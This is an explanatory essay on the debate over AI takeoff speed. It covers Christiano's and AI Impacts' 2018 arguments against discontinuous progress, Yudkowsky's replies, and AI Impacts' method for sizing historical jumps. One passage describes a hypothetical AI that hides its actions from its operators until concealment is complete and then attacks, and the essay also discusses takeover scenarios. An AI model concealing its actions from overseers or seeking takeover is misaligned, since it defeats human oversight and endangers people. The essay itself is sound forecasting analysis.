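# The arguments of Paul Christiano and AI Impacts against discontinuous progress in AI

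## What the disagreement is about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Researchers who expect someone to build it disagree about how suddenly it will arrive. Some think AI will keep improving along its existing trends, with each generation of systems somewhat more useful than the last, until machines do most of the work that people do now. Others think AI will have fairly modest effects until one project gains, perhaps within days, abilities that nobody else can match. The period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones is usually called *takeoff*.

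Two texts from February 2018 made the best-known case for the gradual view. AI Impacts, a research project that gathers evidence on when and how advanced AI will come, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* on 23 February. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posted his essay "Takeoff speeds" the next day. AI Impacts and Christiano each went through the reasons people had offered for expecting a sudden jump and found them unconvincing.

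### A jump in a trend

Extrapolating a trend means fitting a line or curve to past measurements of a quantity and extending it. AI Impacts calls the quantity a progress metric, and defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes the metric substantially above the extended line or curve. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain.

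Explosives give the clearest example. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, measured their power in tree stumps. A weight of explosive that could blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up a little more than three in the 1930s. A decade later, with the first nuclear weapons, the same weight could blow up about nine thousand. The power of a given weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then more than eleven times in about a decade. At two doublings per 1,100 years, eleven more would have taken about 6,000 years, and Grace gives this as the size of the jump. The size depends on which curve one extends. If power had kept growing in a straight line, by two stumps every 1,100 years, it would have taken about five million years to reach nine thousand.

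Most jumps are far smaller. AI Impacts gives the example of computer chess, where the best programs' ratings rose in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress at once. The definition also excludes metrics that start from zero, because jumps in them can be uninformative. For example, the first scooter of a new brand is infinitely many years of progress in "number of scooters of that brand".

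A trend can be smooth in one metric and abrupt in another. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200. A later plot of IQ on a logarithmic scale would show steady growth throughout, though this would not have helped people who were watching the economy to see the change coming.

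### Break, rate and calendar time

"Fast" has meant at least three things in this debate: a break in a trend, a high rate of progress, and a short wait in calendar time. Progress can easily be fast in one sense but not another. Suppose a hypothetical measure of AI ability starts at 1 and takes eight years to double. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the second takes four years and the third takes two. The level after *t* years is 16 / (16 − *t*) throughout, so progress speeds up without any break in the trend.

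| Year | Level | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 2 | 8 years |
| 12 | 4 | 4 years |
| 14 | 8 | 2 years |
| 15 | 16 | 1 year |
| 15.5 | 32 | 6 months |
| 15.98 | 1,024 | under 6 days |

In the last year the level rises 64-fold without jumping. Anyone who had spotted the pattern after three doublings could have predicted all the others, so the discontinuity has size zero. Even a forecaster who missed the pattern, and expected each doubling to take as long as the one before, would have been wrong by four years at the second doubling, two years at the third and less than a week at the tenth. The formula reaches infinity at year 16, so no real process could follow it to the end. Progress before then is continuous, but it would feel like an explosion to people living through the final months.

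A trend can also break without attracting much attention. If a metric that usually grows by 1% a year rises by 15% in one year, it has made fourteen years of progress at its usual rate. That is a clear break in the trend, but hardly anyone outside the field would notice. How soon a system reaches a given capability is a separate question from whether its progress is discontinuous. A system that improves by a steady 10% a year, and needs to be 21% better to do some important job, will get there in two years with no break in the trend or unusual speed, because it was already close.

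The 2018 texts argue against discontinuous progress in AI. In an intelligence explosion, AI does the research that makes better AI, which speeds up further research. AI Impacts says this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that the result could look much like one to us.

Christiano's terminology makes the disagreement harder to follow. He calls his own view "slow takeoff" and gives a test for it based on how long the world economy takes to double, but one heading in his essay reads "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He thinks that if weak AI systems are already useful, they will change the world before strong ones exist, so the large effects will come sooner. In his picture of a fast takeoff, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

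Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leading defender of the sudden view, rejected this framing when he commented on the essay line by line in a chat that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published as a transcript. He objected that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach is not fixed, because it depends on how ability grows with added resources, which is what the two sides dispute. He thinks the slow view usually puts the large effects later, counted from today. He also said that the 3,000% figure does not describe his view, since he expects the economy to grow at about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds. He seems right on the first point, because the slow view can safely be said to put the large effects sooner only if both sides agree on when superintelligence arrives, and they do not.

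### From the 2008 debate to the texts of 2018

Yudkowsky had been defending his position for a decade by the time Christiano wrote. In November and December 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). They mainly disagreed about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". As Haggstrom (2013) summarises Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that is better than humans at building AI builds a smarter one, which builds a smarter one still, and within weeks or even hours the latest is able to take over the world.

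Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It develops a set of tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users. In his view, a small group with the right key ideas therefore does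 not get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that sudden takeovers had happened before, including the rise of human brains. He put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He used recursivity and the way early wins compound to explain why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not.

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* says that Hanson's version of the gradualist view has become less relevant because machine learning has moved so much faster than brain uploading, and that Christiano has taken over the gradualist side.

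By then Christiano had helped start a different approach to the question. He created AI Impacts with Katja Grace, a part-time researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works (MIRI, *An improved “AI Impacts” website*, 2015). Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, described the plan as breaking the question into smaller ones. To learn whether AI will pass human level in a spurt, the project would ask whether AI software often improves in spurts, then when technology in general does, and then why explosives did. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) began as a list of such cases. The project later offered the public between $50 and $500 for good new ones, the journalist Hsu reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. At that stage the list held two large jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors.

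Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, called the debate over takeoff disappointing because it had changed few minds after three years, and complained that much of the evidence was in private conversations. She therefore wrote down every argument for a jump that she knew of, with replies, and asked readers to send her any she had missed. She noted that Christiano "had basically the same idea at the same time". The two had founded AI Impacts together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. But AI Impacts argues from how rarely jumps occur in technology generally, while Christiano argues from the way people develop technologies, with cruder versions coming first.

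Both authors have since become known for other work. Grace was lead author of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a study of experts' forecasts. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting AI systems to act as people intend, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also works on alignment. He then advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he was joining the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit parent, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

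In *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask a newer version of the question: what will the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress in AI look like?

### What depends on the answer

The first thing at stake is whether anyone can see AGI coming. If AI advances gradually, test scores and the rate at which automation replaces workers help indicate how far off AGI is. Grace pointed out in 2015 that these indicators are much less informative if progress is abrupt. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes a sudden takeoff in which conventional wisdom would still put transformative AI thirty years away just before it arrived.

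The pace of progress also affects how safety research can be done. If progress is gradual, researchers can study systems slightly below human level, see how they misbehave, and correct their methods before the stakes become extreme. If it jumps suddenly, they have to finish the theory in advance, without trial and error on similar systems. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have more reason to work on steering governments and companies, while those who expect a fast one have more reason to work out the technical details now.

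Warnings help only if people respond to them. Christiano expected very powerful AI to emerge in a world where strange things were already happening and most people were probably alarmed. Yudkowsky replied that the world was alarmed about Covid too, yet the US drug regulator kept its leisurely pace, and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses. Continuous progress would give people time to act, but whether they would act depends on politics and can't be predicted from technology trends.

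Discontinuity also bears on whether one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. AI Impacts says that such a lead, like a single all-important moment of deployment, arguably requires some large discontinuity. Grace was a little more careful the next day. She thought someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that it was less likely. Her caution is needed because fast enough progress can turn a short lead into a very large one with no break in any trend. On the invented curve above, an actor three months ahead of its rivals is about 3% ahead in year 8, but ahead by a factor of 17 at the tenth doubling. Rivals can copy one another and leak secrets, which would narrow the gap.

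### How far the two authors go

Neither text says that AI will stay weak or advance slowly. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* quotes him as saying that using powerful AI to develop better AI "will lead to runaway growth", and reports from a conversation with him that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. AI Impacts finds the proposed reasons for a jump unconvincing but calls the matter an open question, because many people who have thought about it disagree. Grace went further and said she was probably missing something, since so many of them gave real weight to a takeoff within a single project.

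The two sides can agree on much of what a superintelligent AI would do once it existed. According to Christiano, they mainly disagree about whether weaker AI systems will already have transformed the world before anyone builds a superintelligent one.

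## Christiano's main argument: a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's reason for expecting weaker systems to transform the world first fits in three lines:

1. A worse version of something is easier to build, so before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would affect the world almost as much.
3. So the large effects will begin before the incredibly intelligent AI exists.

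In the essay quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano uses "almost as much" to mean economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The slightly worse AI will itself have had a slightly worse predecessor, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier system, back to those of modest ability. If every step is small, AI's effect on the world rises gradually.

The three lines don't specify how long each step takes. Both premises could be true even if the slightly worse AI came only a week earlier, which would give the world just a week of warning. Christiano needs the steps to add up to years, so he needs a reason why developers would not make most of the progress at once.

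### Why the steps should be small

Christiano expects a slightly worse version to come first because many people will be competing to make AI useful. Developers tend to make the easiest improvements first. If some simple change would make the best system ten times as useful, one of the competing teams has probably made it already. The remaining improvements each take a lot of work for what they add.

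Christiano imagines a company that can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would have paid for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and whoever trained it would have had six months of enormous profits. He thinks someone would almost certainly have found that investment worthwhile. He applies the same reasoning to military power. A rival could have spent less money sooner, gained a fairly large advantage, and used it to take what the company had.

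This argument applies only to things people are trying to improve. Christiano says that features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. AI Impacts treats such metrics as uninteresting. Its example is the number of eight-foot-tall marshmallow unicorns, which might rise suddenly if one rich person took an interest. Progress can also jump in fields with little investment. In another conversation, published with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that DeepMind's AlphaGo could make so much progress at the board game Go because so little had been invested in playing it better.

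Even in a crowded field, a single project can suddenly go from failure to success. Yudkowsky suggested the example of an AI system that starts working only after someone tells its developers about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this will happen to individual projects all the time, but he does not expect it to happen to the best system in the field, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. A newcomer improving faster than the leaders could still overtake them, but he would bet that its first release will be slightly worse than the leader's product, not far better.

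He also said that, as a rule of thumb, he would be surprised by research that produced something worth far more than it cost. A tenfold return would not surprise him if someone had picked the case because it went well.

### The gun that becomes a hundred times more useful

A technology's value might jump even if the technology itself improves in small steps. A boat that gets a little better each year will eventually be good enough to reach the next island, and from then on it is far more useful. AI Impacts calls this the argument from payoff thresholds, and answers it with an example about guns.

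Suppose guns fire at 100 metres per second and extra speed is usually worth little, but a gun firing at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times more useful than one firing at just under 500. Gun makers could charge a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so they will keep adding effort until the gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When they succeed, the speed of the best gun jumps. Buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money hardly changes.

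Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 and gives its owner $200 worth of use, or $2 per dollar spent. Suppose also that a fast gun gives $20,000 worth of use and costs $40,000 to make at first, with the cost halving every two years.

| Year | Cost of a fast gun | Fastest gun worth buying | Most use per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | 100 m/s | $2 |
| 2 | $20,000 | 100 m/s | $2 |
| 4 | $10,000 | 500 m/s | $2 |
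| 6 | $5,000 | 500 m/s | $4 |
| 10 | $1,250 | 500 m/s | $16 |
| 14 | $313 | 500 m/s | $64 |
| 17.3 | $100 | 500 m/s | $200 |

In year 4 the fast gun becomes worth its price, and the top speed on the market goes up fivefold in a day. An army with a million dollars can now buy either 10,000 ordinary guns or 100 fast ones, and gets $2 million worth of use either way, so it is no better armed than it was the day before. The hundredfold gain in use per dollar arrives over the next thirteen years, as the fast gun's cost comes down. Use per dollar was flat before year 4 and doubles every two years afterwards, so its growth rate changes in year 4 but its level doesn't jump.

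This only works if the gun makers know about the threshold. If nobody suspects that 500 metres per second is special, nobody will pay $10,000 to reach it. Someone might reach it by accident in year 17, when a fast gun costs $100, and use per dollar would suddenly go from $2 to $200. The same would happen if money could not buy the extra speed early, for example because the fast gun needed an alloy that nobody had discovered.

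Extra effort also can't offset a gain worth more than all the money available. A gun maker can spend a hundred times more on a gun, but no company can spend as much as control of the world would be worth to it. AGI might offer a gain that large, and the example doesn't cover that case.

AI Impacts calls its argument theoretical and says it does not know how well the evidence supports it. It cites nuclear weapons as one supporting case. They are the main historical exception to gradual progress, but while they jumped in explosive power per unit of weight, they did not obviously jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts adds that even if value often jumped at thresholds, expecting a large jump from AGI would still require a separate reason.

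### A precursor with 95% of the ideas

Yudkowsky accepts that something slightly worse nearly always comes first, but he thinks this is often true in a way that doesn't help. He says that scientists at the University of Chicago had a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction just one hour before they had the first that could. People had also built and experimented with other nuclear systems, but these produced little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He predicts that after any fast takeoff, however abrupt, people will be able to point to earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one.

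He rejects the step from "there was a precursor" to "the precursor had nearly the same impact", calling it "a massively invalid reasoning step". A precursor may contain 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later AI without having 95% of its intelligence. He asks for an example of a paper that had all but one of the ideas of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's inventor, and that led, a year before Bitcoin, to a cryptocurrency with 10% as many transactions. He also asks for a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth 10% as much. He makes the same point about chimpanzees and humans, and says he has trouble thinking of any clear case that follows Christiano's pattern.

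Yudkowsky thinks that even where intelligence improves smoothly, the world it acts on is full of thresholds. One of his examples is an AI that wants to act without its operators' knowledge. If it can hide only 95% of what its actions mean, it does nothing, because it doesn't want to get caught. A small further gain in skill lets it hide everything, and it then launches a full attack.

Most of his other thresholds come from rules and bureaucracy. An AI that cuts the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour changes little, because getting permission takes far longer. AGI technology might drive cars perfectly well, but the cars will stay off the roads unless it can also change officials' minds. He says that modern economies reward cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the bureaucracy. A 10% better version of the digital currency e-gold would have failed because e-gold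 was already illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin. On this view, weak AI earns little because it cannot get past the rules, and the first AI that can do so changes everything.

These are payoff thresholds again, so AI Impacts' answer about the gun should apply to some of them. If getting past regulators is worth a lot of money, companies will spend heavily to do it, and the first success will be expensive. But the answer doesn't apply to the AI that hides its actions, because no ordinary developer is trying to build such a system, so nobody is paying to reach that threshold early. Christiano says that features nobody is optimising can change rapidly, and complete concealment is one of these.

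Yudkowsky stresses that he is giving counterexamples, not a forecast. He only has to describe one possible world in which the precursor exists and the impact does not to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. That would refute a claim that smooth progress is certain, but Christiano claims only that it is likely. To weaken that claim, Yudkowsky would have to show that cases like Bitcoin are common among important technologies, or that AGI resembles those cases more than it resembles other important technologies.

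He also objects to where "Takeoff speeds" places the burden of proof. He reads it as assuming smooth progress and then finding possible gaps in each argument against it. One could write the reverse essay, he says, assuming a fast takeoff and finding gaps in the arguments for a slow one. He is right that someone could write that essay, but they would have to defend fast takeoff as the default against the historical record, which Christiano and AI Impacts think favours smooth progress.

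Yudkowsky concedes that if there were no sharp thresholds in the technology, the intelligence it produces or the world's response, people could make a lot of money from a more primitive version of any technology able to take over the world. He can imagine a company earning money from a superhuman translator for six months before the world ends, but he doesn't think this would change the outcome.

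### Missing ideas and worse results

Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his view ruled out a world-ending prototype that had no profitable predecessor with 90% of the same technology. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about that. He claimed instead that earlier systems could already do practically the same things as the decisive system.

A currency design with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas might not work at all, in which case it would not be a slightly worse Bitcoin in Christiano's sense. His claim is about a technology's results, and Yudkowsky's examples count against a claim about its ingredients. The examples still weaken Christiano's argument somewhat, because they suggest that adding one last part can take a technology from not working to working. If so, nobody could have built a version that was 5% worse, and the size of the jump would depend on how powerful the technology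 was when it first worked.

Christiano thinks the first version of a technology is usually weak. He said that people had to make the Wright Flyer much better before it was important, that flying became more like an industry as they did so, and that this is closely related to why so few people were working on flight at first. In another of the conversations published by Yudkowsky and Christiano, the researcher Ajeya Cotra explained that he expects smooth progress in metrics that large numbers of people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. The first flight was a sudden jump in the height flown, which almost nobody was trying to improve, but aircraft made a big difference to travel only after decades of investment.

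Cotra and Yudkowsky disagree about which event in AI corresponds to the first flight. Cotra said that in Christiano's view it has already happened, with something like AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew attention to deep learning in 2012. The later history of aircraft corresponds to the years since. Yudkowsky compares the first flight to AGI itself. He wrote, "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly", and he doubts that anyone could have predicted the flight by studying earlier vehicles.

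Both comparisons fit the history of aviation, so the example can't show which is better. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, pointed out that the quality of a prototype depends largely on the technology's physical properties. The first aeroplane was feeble because of facts about engines and wings, but whether the first AGI will be feeble depends on facts about intelligence, which the two sides also dispute.

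### Secrets in a large industry

Gun makers can invest to reach a threshold only if they know it exists. Yudkowsky made a similar point about AGI using the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could find out but few yet know. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's view requires the path to AGI to have no secrets, so that nobody can spend $1 billion on computing power for the key approach before someone else has spent $100 million on it. For that to hold, many powerful actors must know which approach will work and how profitable it will be, and they must have invested as soon as they could.

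Yudkowsky has written fiction about a world that works like this. Investors there had calculated that fast vaccines would be very profitable in a pandemic, so the factories were ready before Covid-19 appeared. "This world, however, is not Earth", he wrote. He made a similar argument from the stock market. Shares connected with Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, were falling sharply in September 2021, several weeks after he had first read about its problems. He asked why investors in AI would act early enough to smooth out its effects if traders react late in a market that almost anyone can enter. Christiano replied that the overall market had fallen only 1.5% over the last few days, and 2.5% in the two weeks before that. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings in shares closely connected with Evergrande.

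Christiano answered the point about secrets in the discussion he published with Ngo and colleagues. He granted that the Wright brothers "knew a bit of stuff", but said that making something valuable generally takes many separate pieces of knowledge. He added that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot more. He considers this an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning or semiconductors, and he thinks small ideas rarely have a big impact without a great deal of further work.

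He based this on two beliefs. One is that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology. The other is that bigger rewards attract more people, which he called a slightly weaker fact about society. He said that the two "combine disjunctively", meaning that either alone would support his conclusion. A small team with one clever idea can't do a large amount of work before others catch up, and if the reward is large and visible, other teams will already be looking for ways to get it.

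Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said that Christiano's argument also required AGI to cost something like $100 billion, several parties to invest $10 billion first, and the $10 billion systems to bring large benefits. Yudkowsky said that a job sometimes takes 20 people, or even 200, and that core research teams often don't work well beyond about 50. A project of that size is a lot of work and can still take an industry by surprise.

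He also thinks that the total amount of money in a field is a poor guide to whether it has secrets. Far more was spent on transport than on the Wright Flyer, and far more on military research than on the first nuclear pile. In his view, advances very often come from places with too little investment for two teams to be trying the same thing. Trillions of dollars could go into AI while the system that matters is an odd prototype outside the mainstream. He concedes that the path to AGI might lie where everyone is already looking, but says this would be unlike most of the history of technology he knows. He noted that even in chipmaking, where rivals invest billions, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had a lead in 2021 and Intel had one before it.

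Christiano accepted that the two of them differ over whether AGI will be more like an innovation or more like an industry. He said innovations start small and become more like industries as they grow, which is why they rarely have big impacts at the start. He called deep learning "an absolutely stereotypical industry" that is growing fast and becoming more predictable, with fewer big surprises each year.

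The pattern Christiano describes is good evidence about approaches that many teams are already pursuing, but much weaker evidence about an approach nobody has tried, because researchers can use up the easy gains only where they have looked. Bensinger also made this point, saying that even a perfectly efficient market can't reflect undiscovered facts about physics. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest if AGI comes from scaling up and improving the methods that already get most of the funding.

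### Which premise each side rejects

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a worse version comes first. In the conversation with Cotra, Christiano said it was obvious that an AI able to "foom" in two hours would come after one that needed two years to do it, and Yudkowsky replied, "we surely agree there!" They dispute whether the slower one comes more than two years earlier, which would give it time to finish before the faster one exists. Yudkowsky also denies that the worse version would have almost as much effect as the better one. Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's assumption that a cheap and enormous gain could still be available to the leader of a large industry.

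One can test whether the steps are small by plotting the performance of AI models against their size. Christiano told Cotra and Yudkowsky that any big break in that relationship would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's side. He said the same of a change in method that helped as much as making a model ten times larger, on tasks that ought to be worth a lot of money, though he expected perhaps one such change in any given important task. He also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending leapt from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, because developers would have had little time to use up the easy gains.

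It is harder to judge whether weaker systems have large effects. Christiano said that an AI that looked very smart without adding much value would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He also said that if a system able to end the world could appear suddenly, products earning $100 billion a year should appear suddenly too. But Yudkowsky expects regulation to hold back most such products, so their absence would not be strong evidence against his view. A long run of smooth progress would not be strong evidence against it either, since his view allows AI to improve gradually for years and then extremely fast.

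Industries with few rules are therefore the most informative place to look. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated business such as Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano expected Codex's income to start at less than $10 million a year and then roughly double every year.

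## How AI Impacts measures a discontinuity

Christiano and Yudkowsky both cite examples from the history of technology to support their views. To go beyond individual examples, AI Impacts needed a rule for identifying a jump that would work for technologies as different as bridges, explosives and chess programs. Several people worked on its investigation between 2015 and 2019, using somewhat different methods that they tried to make consistent in 2019. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019.

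### From a suggestion to a set of records

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have shown a discontinuity. They asked people they knew, posted on Facebook and Quora, offered the public a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. When they wrote up the method, around fifty suggestions were still unexamined or only partly examined.

To test a suggestion like "Eli Whitney's cotton gin" for a discontinuity, researchers must first choose a metric. A gin removes the seeds from cotton, and a better one might increase the amount a worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or reduce injuries. Any of these could jump without the others. AI Impacts chose metrics that seemed likely to show a jump and for which it could find data, and it set many suggestions aside for lack of figures. It warns that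 because it was looking for jumps, its cases probably include more large ones than a fair sample would.

AI Impacts also avoided metrics that nobody cares about and near-copies of a metric that had already jumped. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, so does explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb, and anyone could invent many more metrics like that.

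For each metric, the researchers listed the best value they were confident someone had reached by each date. If a source gave a range of 10 to 12 for 1909, they entered 10. If they knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015. Entering the lower value can make the next record look like a bigger advance than it was, so they sometimes noted where this made a difference.

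### The formula

A record can count as a discontinuity only if there are at least two earlier points, because one point doesn't make a trend. AI Impacts also passes over records where it suspects that earlier data are missing, or where the value is too uncertain. For the rest it calculates:

size = (progress since the last point ÷ past annual rate) − years since the last point

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

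If the trend is exponential, equal percentage gains count as equal progress, and the calculation uses logarithms:

size = (log of new value − log of last value) ÷ (past annual rise in the log) − years since the last point

Suppose the metric in the example had taken 150 years to grow from 300 to 600. That is an average of two units a year, so a straight line still gives a discontinuity of 95 years. On an exponential trend, the metric doubles once every 150 years. Going from 600 to 800 is log₂(800/600), or about 0.415 of a doubling, which would take 62 years. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves 57. For a rising metric, an exponential through the same two points always gives a smaller discontinuity than a straight line, because by the last point the exponential is climbing faster than its average rate.

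AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years, and large if it is 100 years or more. It calls both kinds substantial, and doesn't report anything smaller.

A hundred years of progress is a much larger gain in a fast field than in a slow one. The cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's largest ships grew by about 0.4% a year between 1637 and 1855. At that rate, a ship with 53% more capacity than the last one would be 100 years ahead. In a metric that doubles every year, even a sudden fiftyfold jump would be less than six years ahead, and AI Impacts would not report it. The size classes therefore make jumps look rarer in fast-moving technologies, even if people would find those jumps very striking.

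### Choosing the trend to extend

Choosing the past rate used in the formula takes considerable judgment. The researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and they don't usually look for a curve that fits better. If the trend doesn't bend upwards, they tend to call it linear, and in doubtful cases they lean towards exponential.

AI Impacts then takes the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period, instead of fitting a line to all the points. This makes the calculation easy to check, but the result depends heavily on where the period starts. For example, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in land speed records when it measured progress from the first record onwards. When it split the same records into several shorter trends, it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Progress had sped up from 1.8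 to 164 miles per hour per year around when the first jet-propelled cars appeared, so the records mainly show a change in growth rate.

The researchers reconsider the trend at each new data point. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might compare a record from 1992 with the steep trend since 1967. They don't expect faster progress after a single jump, but after two in a row they generally start a new trend. A lasting increase in speed can therefore appear in their results as a couple of discontinuities, followed by ordinary progress at the new rate.

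This procedure is a little like asking what a forecaster would have expected at the time, but the two can give different answers. *Description vs simulated prediction*, by one of the project's researchers, illustrates the difference with the second telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The first cable, in 1858, worked extremely badly, and the second, in 1866, worked about as well as other good cables of the day. By AI Impacts' method, the second was more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. A forecaster in 1860 would have ignored the trend and asked how soon someone would pay for a normal cable.

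The essay describes what happened rather than what an imaginary forecaster would have thought, partly because the latter is hard to work out. This is reasonable, but it means the size of a discontinuity doesn't measure how surprised informed people were.

### Stalls and first appearances

Since the formula subtracts the years that passed, catching up after a stall does not count as a discontinuity. If a metric that used to gain two units a year stays flat for a century and then gains 200 units at once, the discontinuity's size is zero, even though the jump would astonish people who had lived through the stall.

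In 1884, for example, the Washington Monument became the tallest structure ever built, about nine metres taller than Lincoln Cathedral, which had set its record in 1311. In AI Impacts' data, record heights had risen by an average of 1.4 centimetres a year since 10,000 BC. At that rate the increase would have taken 679 years, but it took 573, so the monument was 106 years ahead of the trend. This 6% gain counts as a large discontinuity because earlier progress was so slow.

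AI Impacts does not count a metric's first move from zero, as with the first scooter of a new brand. It argues that this rule would not exclude important new abilities, because they would also cause a jump in some broader metric that people had already made progress on. AGI could be the first technology to do something important, but if it transformed the economy, it would also improve the "ability to turn resources into financial profit", which people already have.

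The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, supports this answer. There were no earlier ones to compare it with, but AI Impacts compared its speed with that of ships and recorded a jump. The answer holds only if researchers look at broad enough metrics, and AI Impacts admits that it may not have done so.

### The *Great Eastern*

The shape of the trend can matter more than any of these rules. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 had roughly six times the volume of its nearest rival. It could carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling, but there was never enough demand for the voyage. It ran at a loss for years before a new owner used it to lay telegraph cables.

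AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. It had good reason to think this was fair, because the *Persia*, the largest ship in the world three years before the *Great Eastern*, was only about 4% bigger than the largest warship. Since the world record can never be below the navy's, such a small gap means the world record can't have been rising much faster than the navy's.

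AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) measures ships mainly by an old formula that estimates cargo capacity from length and width. The navy's record warship measured 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855, and the *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons. AI Impacts reports the exponential and hyperbolic sizes in the table below, and the other figures follow from the same two warships.

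| Shape of trend | Expected record in 1858 | Year the trend reaches 22,990 tons | Size of the discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3,885 tons | 3645 | 1,787 years |
| Exponential | 3,903 tons | 2274 | 416 years |
| Hyperbola | 4,167 tons | 1869 | 11 years |

A hyperbola, like the invented curve for AI ability above, reaches infinity on a fixed date. The one that AI Impacts used is:

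tonnage = (1 ÷ (*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants. On this curve, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line, and the tonnage becomes infinite when that line reaches zero, in about 1869. A ship of a million tons launched in 1858 would have been only 11 years ahead of this curve. Measuring the ships by displacement (their weight) gives similar results, with 407 years on an exponential trend and 13 years on a hyperbola.

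All three curves gave almost the same forecast for 1858, and the ship was more than five times as big as any of them predicted. The sizes of the discontinuity differ so much because they depend on where each curve goes after 1858, which nobody could have observed at the time.

Later ships did not follow either of AI Impacts' curves, one of which implied infinitely large ships in 1869 and the other no ship as big as the *Great Eastern* until 2274. A longer ship appeared in 1899, and one with a greater gross tonnage in 1901. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere therefore estimated that the *Great Eastern* was about 41 years ahead, based on how long it held the record for length. This method doesn't require a curve, but it could only be applied decades later, once a longer ship had been built.

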